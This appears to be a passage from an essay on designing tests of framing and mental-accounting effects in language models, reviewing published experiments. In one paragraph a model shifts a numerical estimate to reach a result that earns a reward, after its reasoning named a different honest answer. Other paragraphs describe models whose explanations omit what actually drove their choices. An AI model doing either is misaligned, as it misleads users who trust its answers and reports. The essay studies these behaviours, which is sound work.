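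To check whether the model is just giving the typical person's answer, the tester can ask it in separate sessions what most people would do. If its predictions differ from its own choices, it is at least not just doing that, but if they match in every cell, she can't tell. Assigning the model a personality makes this problem worse. When Bose described gpt-oss-120B as sceptical and independent-minded, the 62-point framing effect became a 32-point effect in the opposite direction. The main test should therefore assign no personality, and the tester should also include a task in which the decision is the model's own, such as whether to delete a file.

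She can ask the model why it chose as it did, but models can write a convincing reason that played no part in the choice. A reply that the bill might turn up would therefore not be direct evidence for Neumann's explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers reordered answer options to bias GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. The models often picked the biased option, but their explanations never mentioned the order. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) studies cases in which a model has settled on its answer before it writes any reasoning.

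Newer models do this as well. Betley and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for the number of spots on all living giraffes and told it that an estimate below 40 million would send money to a good cause. In one run, the summary of its reasoning began at 54 million and described 48 million as the honest answer. The model then lowered its assumed number of spots per giraffe and finished at 36 million. Qwen3.6 was more open about such adjustments and often wrote that it was aiming for the estimate that would help the good cause.

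An explanation is still useful for suggesting another experiment. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) checks explanations by changing the prompt and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation implies. The finality statement tests the explanation "the bill might turn up" in the same way. If the model gives that reason but buys just as often after the bill has burned, the reason doesn't explain its choice.

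### From results to conclusions

The table assumes that the tester used new stories, treated the story as the unit of analysis and fixed her bounds in advance. None of the patterns measures the model's risk attitude. The tester needs the separate gambles for that.

| Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| The finality statement lowers both cash purchases and the reported chance of recovery, and the graded series shows an effect of similar size | A belief in recovery probably explains the drop |
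| The same, but the graded series shows a smaller effect | Belief may explain part of the drop, up to the size seen in the graded series |
| Cash purchases fall but the reported chance of recovery doesn't | The statement changed the choice, but the tester can't credit belief |
| The reported chance falls but cash purchases stay the same, with room to move | No sign that belief affected this choice |
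| The residual gap's interval excludes zero, and the model reports that both losses are permanent | The model responds to what was lost or how the scenario describes it. The cause could be mental accounting, a deliberate budget or the wording |
| The residual gap's interval lies entirely within the bounds | No residual gap large enough to matter in stories of this kind |
| The residual gap's interval includes zero and extends beyond the bounds | Cannot tell. Run more stories |
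| The gap appears only in the theatre problem or when the prompt names the experiment | The model probably knows the published result. No conclusion about its ordinary choices |
| The gap changes when the prompt announces a test | The result depends on the test setting and may not hold in ordinary use |
| Nearly all answers are the same in both cells | Cannot tell. Change the price or use a rating |
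| Different assumptions about refusals could remove or reverse the gap | Cannot tell |
| The model's choices match its predictions for a typical person | Cannot tell whether the gap is the model's own or one it expects of people |

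## What published tests of AI systems have and have not separated

Researchers have given language models many classic decision problems, usually to see whether the models choose as people do. Some of these tests state every probability, and a few measure beliefs directly. None of the tests below changes whether a loss is final while keeping everything else the same. Most used models that have since been replaced, so each result applies only to the models named with it.

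### The lost-ticket problem on language models

The mental accounting test in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* is the closest published test of AI systems to the lost-ticket problem. The researchers tested 20 models available in 2024 for 30 biases. They wrote a pair of templates for each bias, and GPT-4o filled in the details for 200 business situations, five times each, giving 1,000 pairs per bias. The researchers copied shared details from one template to the other, so the two versions in each pair match well apart from the intended differences.

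Among other differences, the two losses in the mental accounting pair differ in whether they are final, as in the 1981 experiment, and running the test 1,000 times doesn't remove that flaw. The researchers report evidence of all 30 biases in at least some of the models, but a model that seemed to keep separate accounts may have assumed that it could recover one of the losses.

The scores also can't be compared with the 42-point human gap, because models answered on a seven- or 11-point scale and the researchers divided the difference between the two answers by the larger answer. When they measured answers from zero, a fall from 6 to 3 and a fall from 2 to 1 both counted as a change of one half.

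There may be other runs of the ticket problem. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) cites a working paper called *Can LLMs mimic human-like mental accounting and behavioral biases?*, but it is unclear from the title whether that paper includes the problem.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, adapted a different problem from the 1981 paper, one in which nobody loses anything. In the original, people decide whether to drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a calculator, and more of them make the trip when the calculator costs $15 than when it costs $125. GPT-4 gave the usual human answers in 81% of runs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B did so every time. Claude 3 Opus gave answers that were neither rational nor typical of people. Because there is no loss to recover, a belief about recovery can't explain the usual human pattern, so three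 of the four models could produce something like mental accounting without such a belief. Those three may also have recognised the problem, which is famous.

### Preference questions and belief questions

Bini and colleagues asked 12 models, released between 2022 and 2024, six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs. Each model answered each question 100 times. They count an answer to a preference question as irrational if it departs from expected utility theory, and an answer to a belief question as irrational if it departs from Bayes' law, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The table shows the results for the largest recent model in each family.

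| Model | Preference questions answered mostly as people do, out of 6 | Belief questions answered mostly rationally, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Compared with their predecessors, these four models gave rational answers about 23 percentage points less often on preference questions and 41 points more often on belief questions. Most of the belief questions have a correct answer that a model can work out, such as the chance of heads after a run of tails. The preference questions are about what the model would choose, and several can be judged only by whether its choices are consistent. A model that got better at statistics would therefore improve on the belief questions without any change in how it weighs risks.

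The division between preferences and beliefs is also imprecise. Ambiguity aversion, the tendency to choose known odds over unknown ones, counts as a preference, and all four models showed it in every run. But the same tendency could also result from a belief that whoever set the unknown odds made them unfavourable.

The same problem affects an investment task from Bini and colleagues, in which models saw a year of a stock's price history and decided how much of 1,000 units to invest. Larger models responded more to visually striking price movements, as people do, and Bini and colleagues treat this as evidence about preferences. But a striking rise could also make a model expect higher returns. They asked models to forecast an artificial random series, but not the stocks. Asking for a forecast and an investment on the same chart would have helped to separate preferences from expectations.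 Ouyang and colleagues' investment question to 50 models doesn't separate them either.

### When a gain becomes a loss

One of Bini and colleagues' preference questions comes close to a proper test of the effect of wording. In one version, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between a sure $500 more and an even chance of another $1,000. In the other, it has received $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for sure and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both, the sure option leaves it $1,500 better off and the gamble $1,000 or $2,000. The question gives every probability and amount, so the model has little to assume.

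GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the sure gain but gambled on the loss in all 100 runs, as most people do. Llama 3 70B took the sure option both times in every run. A belief about recovery is unlikely to explain why the other three models switched. However, the question's wording closely follows a well-known 1979 paper, so they may have learned the answers.

However, the scoring mixes consistency with risk attitude. Bini and colleagues call a model rational only if it takes the sure option both times, so they would put a model that gambled both times in the "other" category, even though it would be just as consistent.

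Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared how 20 models and 360 Americans chose under gains and losses, using three pairs of gambles. The models fell into two groups, reasoning and conversational. The choices of reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of a hypothetical agent that always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff. For conversational models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlations were below 0.5. Switching between gains and losses affected the conversational models strongly and the reasoning models very little. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning accounted for most of the difference between the groups.

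Ge and colleagues call this sensitivity to framing, but their formula seems to measure something else. If p is the share of runs in which a model picks a particular option, then

frame consistency = 1 − the average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|.

A model gets a perfect score if it always picks an option when the payoffs are gains and never picks it when they are losses. This scoring makes sense only if the loss version reverses every payoff, so that winning $100 becomes losing $100. Winning and losing $100 are different outcomes, so a model that treats them differently isn't showing a framing effect in the sense used here.

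Suppose the choice is between a sure $45 and an even chance of $100, and then between the same amounts as losses.

| Decision-maker | Gains | Losses | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the average payoff | Gamble | Sure loss | 1 |
| Avoids risk both times | Sure gain | Sure loss | 0 |
| Avoids risk for gains, seeks it for losses | Sure gain | Gamble | 1 |

A model that consistently avoids risk gets the worst possible score, while one that follows the pattern prospect theory describes in people gets a perfect score. This may be why the human participants seemed less sensitive to framing than the conversational models, a result that surprised Ge and colleagues. The finding about reasoning models still shows that they mostly choose the option with the better average outcome when a prompt states the odds, but it doesn't show how they would respond to two descriptions of the same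 outcome.

Another part of the study comes closer to separating beliefs from risk attitudes. Instead of stating the odds, some prompts listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option, so the model had to estimate the odds itself. All the frontier models then moved away from choosing the option with the highest average payoff, and the conversational ones moved much further. They may have misjudged the odds or become more cautious because the odds were uncertain. A small sample can also mislead a careful reader, since an option with a 70% chance of paying could easily pay 15 times out of 20. Ge and colleagues asked for choices and sometimes for explanations, but asking for the estimated odds as well would have shown how much of the change came from belief.

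### Losses that sound permanent

*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. Each scenario offered a choice of three options with the same average gain: a certain half point, a 50% chance of one point, or a 25% chance of two. In the loss version, the options prevented losses or won back what the other side had taken. Payne scored the options 0, 1 and 2 from safest to riskiest, and measured the framing effect as the average score in the loss version minus the average in the gain version.

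The published scores don't support the abstract's claim that military scenarios produced far larger framing effects than civilian ones. The table shows these scores averaged over the five models, along with what the loss version implies about permanence.

| Scenario | Average framing effect | Permanence in the loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | +1.67 | Two minutes left, and the chance of the title "will be lost" |
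| Border dispute | +0.43 | "Permanent loss" of territory |
| Maritime crisis | +0.32 | Control of the waters lost "permanently" |
| Border dispute, in French | +0.19 | Permanent loss of territory |
| Business merger | −0.03 | Continuing decline, not described as permanent |
| Trade route | −0.04 | "Permanent damage" to trade relationships |
| Career change | −0.51 | Continuing decline, not described as permanent |

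A civilian scenario produced by far the largest effect, but the effects in the military scenarios were more consistent in direction, with the models generally taking more risk in the loss version. In the career scenario, all five models showed the opposite pattern.

Readers could easily assume that losses are more permanent in some of these settings than in others. A lost final can't be replayed, and a country may never regain lost territory, but a company can win back market share and a person can rebuild a career. The wording strengthens the contrast, because all the military and trade scenarios mention permanence in the loss version and none do in the gain version. The description and the finality of the loss therefore change together, as in the lost-ticket problem.

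The effects tend to be largest in the scenarios where the loss sounds most final. That fits the idea that beliefs about permanence matter, but the seven scenarios differ in too many other ways to establish it, and the trade scenario goes against it.

Two replies from o3 to military scenarios show how beliefs about recoverability could affect a choice. In a loss version, o3 took the moderate risk and objected that negotiating "concedes half the area permanently", although the prompt didn't say that a settlement would be permanent. In a gain version, it chose to negotiate, partly, it said, because a deal would help with later treaties. It treated half the territory as a final result in the first case and as a step towards more in the second. These are only two replies, and the stated reasons may not have caused the choices, but a tester could investigate further by adding to both versions either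 that the settlement is final or that talks about the rest will resume next year.

A coach whose only goal is to win the title could rationally play safe in one version of the championship scenario and gamble in the other, because options with equal average points can give different chances of winning. This may explain the models' choices without a framing effect or a belief about permanence. In the gain version, the teams are level, so a certain half-point lead should win the title if it holds, and the models took that option 89% of the time. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind, so half a point wouldn't help, and the models took the riskiest option 86% of the time. GPT-4o explained in one reply that this option was the only realistic chance to turn the game around.

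Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 a version in mathematical notation, and the framing effect disappeared. GPT-4o said it was indifferent in 98% of runs, and o3 did in all of them. When they had to choose, both took the certain option every time. Payne concludes that the bias lies in the language. But removing the story also removes everything a model might believe about territory, allies or permanence, so the result can't show which of these mattered. In the replies Payne reprints, o3 also uses a linear value function, which makes the three options equal by definition. Its answers therefore show that it can do the calculation but reveal little about its risk attitude.

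### Cautious bids in an endless game

A test can instead change the structure of a gamble and check whether the answers change sensibly. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, tested 28 models this way with the St Petersburg game. A fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the player wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and double again for each further toss. The chance of stopping on toss n is 1/2ⁿ and the prize is $2ⁿ, so each possible toss adds $1 to the average payoff. The number of tosses has no limit, so the average is infinite, yet people will pay only a small amount to play.

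Most of the models also made small bids. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of the 28 bid a finite amount, with a median of $10. These bids resemble ordinary human caution, but they could also come from a correct belief that nobody could pay the largest prizes. If payouts were capped at $1,048,576, the prize for 20 tosses, the game would pay only $21 on average.

Huang and colleagues then limited the game to 20 tosses, which gives it an average payoff of $21, and 26 of the models bid that amount. Given these counts, at least 11 models must have bid more for the limited game than for the original. No risk attitude can justify this, because the limited game never pays more than the original and sometimes pays less. Doubting that large prizes would be paid doesn't justify it either, because a model with that doubt should value the two games about equally. The models more likely calculated the average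 payoff when it was finite and gave an amount a person might plausibly bid when it wasn't.

Huang and colleagues also told the models that the player had either $100 or $10,000, and the bids often changed only weakly or inconsistently. This bears directly on the lost-ticket problem because, under the buying rule, a vague hope of finding a $10 bill matters only by making the theatregoer expect to be richer. If wealth has little effect on a model's choices even when the prompt states it, that hope is unlikely to affect them. The games differ from the ticket problem, though, so a tester would have to check this with the ticket problem itself.

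Asking the models to answer like a human often lowered their bids but left most of the other patterns in place. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes a more direct test for imitation. Before making their own choices, some models read that most people in an earlier experiment turned down most of a set of coin-toss lotteries, while others read that most people accepted nearly all of them. The coin is fair in both cases, so a model that follows the majority is not responding to different odds. Its choices would then be weak evidence of any risk attitude of its own.

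### Caution at the poker table

In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models, the newest named in these tests, play no-limit Texas Hold'em, a poker game in which players bet on cards their opponents can't see. They recorded how often each model chose to put chips in before the shared cards appeared, and how often it raised the stakes then. When each model played against copies of itself, GPT-5.4 chose to put chips in on about 45% of hands. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so on between 18% and 23%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro fell in between.

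These differences were stable over 30 sessions of 100 hands, and Rong and colleagues describe them as risk preferences. But they didn't ask the models to estimate their chances of winning. Gemini won 81% of the hands it entered and GPT-5.4 won 40%. Gemini may have demanded better odds or underestimated its weaker hands. Beliefs about opponents also matter, because a player who expects cautious opponents to fold has a good reason to bet more often, whatever its attitude to risk. When the six models played each other, GPT-5.4 entered more hands than before and Gemini entered fewer. Sun and colleagues' study at least recorded how dangerous each model thought its situation was.

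Rong and colleagues also varied the stakes. As the larger of the two forced bets rose from 10 to 200 chips, with 1,000 chips per player, most models entered fewer hands. Claude's rate fell by nearly five percentage points with each of the three increases, while Gemini's hardly changed. Most models also became more cautious when they alone had a smaller stack. The comparisons are well controlled, but both changes alter the best strategy even for a risk-neutral player, so a change in play doesn't necessarily show risk aversion.

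The prompt lists every player's chips but not what happens to a player who runs out. A model has a reason to protect its last 100 chips if it assumes that running out would eliminate it, but not if it assumes it would get a new stack. A good paired test of finality would use two games that are identical except for which of these rules the prompt states.

### Tests of finality and of what an agent can undo

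The table compares the designs by whether they control beliefs about the odds and beliefs about permanence.

| Test | Models | Beliefs about the odds | Finality of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, mental accounting pair | 20 models from 2024 or earlier | Not measured | Stated for one loss only |
| Bini and colleagues | 12 models from 2022 to 2024 | Fixed in most risk questions, measured in separate questions | Not varied |
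| *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* | Five, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Fixed | "Permanent" in some loss versions only |
| Ge and colleagues | 20, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed in some prompts, left to the model in others | Not varied |
| Huang and colleagues | 28, tested for a June 2026 paper | Fixed | Not varied |
| Rong and colleagues | Six, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not measured | Not stated |

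*Representation Without Control* comes closer to varying whether a loss is final. It tests whether language models, like people, take more risk after a paper loss than after a settled one. But settling a loss both closes the mental account and ends the chance of breaking even, so even a clear effect would fit either explanation.

For AI agents, the more practical question is whether they know which of their actions they can undo. None of the tests in the table examines this. The change of verbs in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* doesn't test it either, because an agent can respond to a verb without knowing whether the action is reversible.

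For a direct test, the tester would need to carry out a set of actions on a copy of the system and try to reverse each one. Some should be easier or harder to reverse than they look, such as a delete command on a server that keeps hourly copies, or an "unsend" button that doesn't work once the recipient has opened the message. The agent would estimate its chance of undoing each action and then, in a separate session, decide whether to take it. If the agent deletes the only copy of a file because it is 95% sure it can restore it, its belief is wrong, and better information about the system might be enough to stop it. If it deletes the file despite putting the chance at 5%, the tester has to look at how much the agent values the file and how it weighs the risk.
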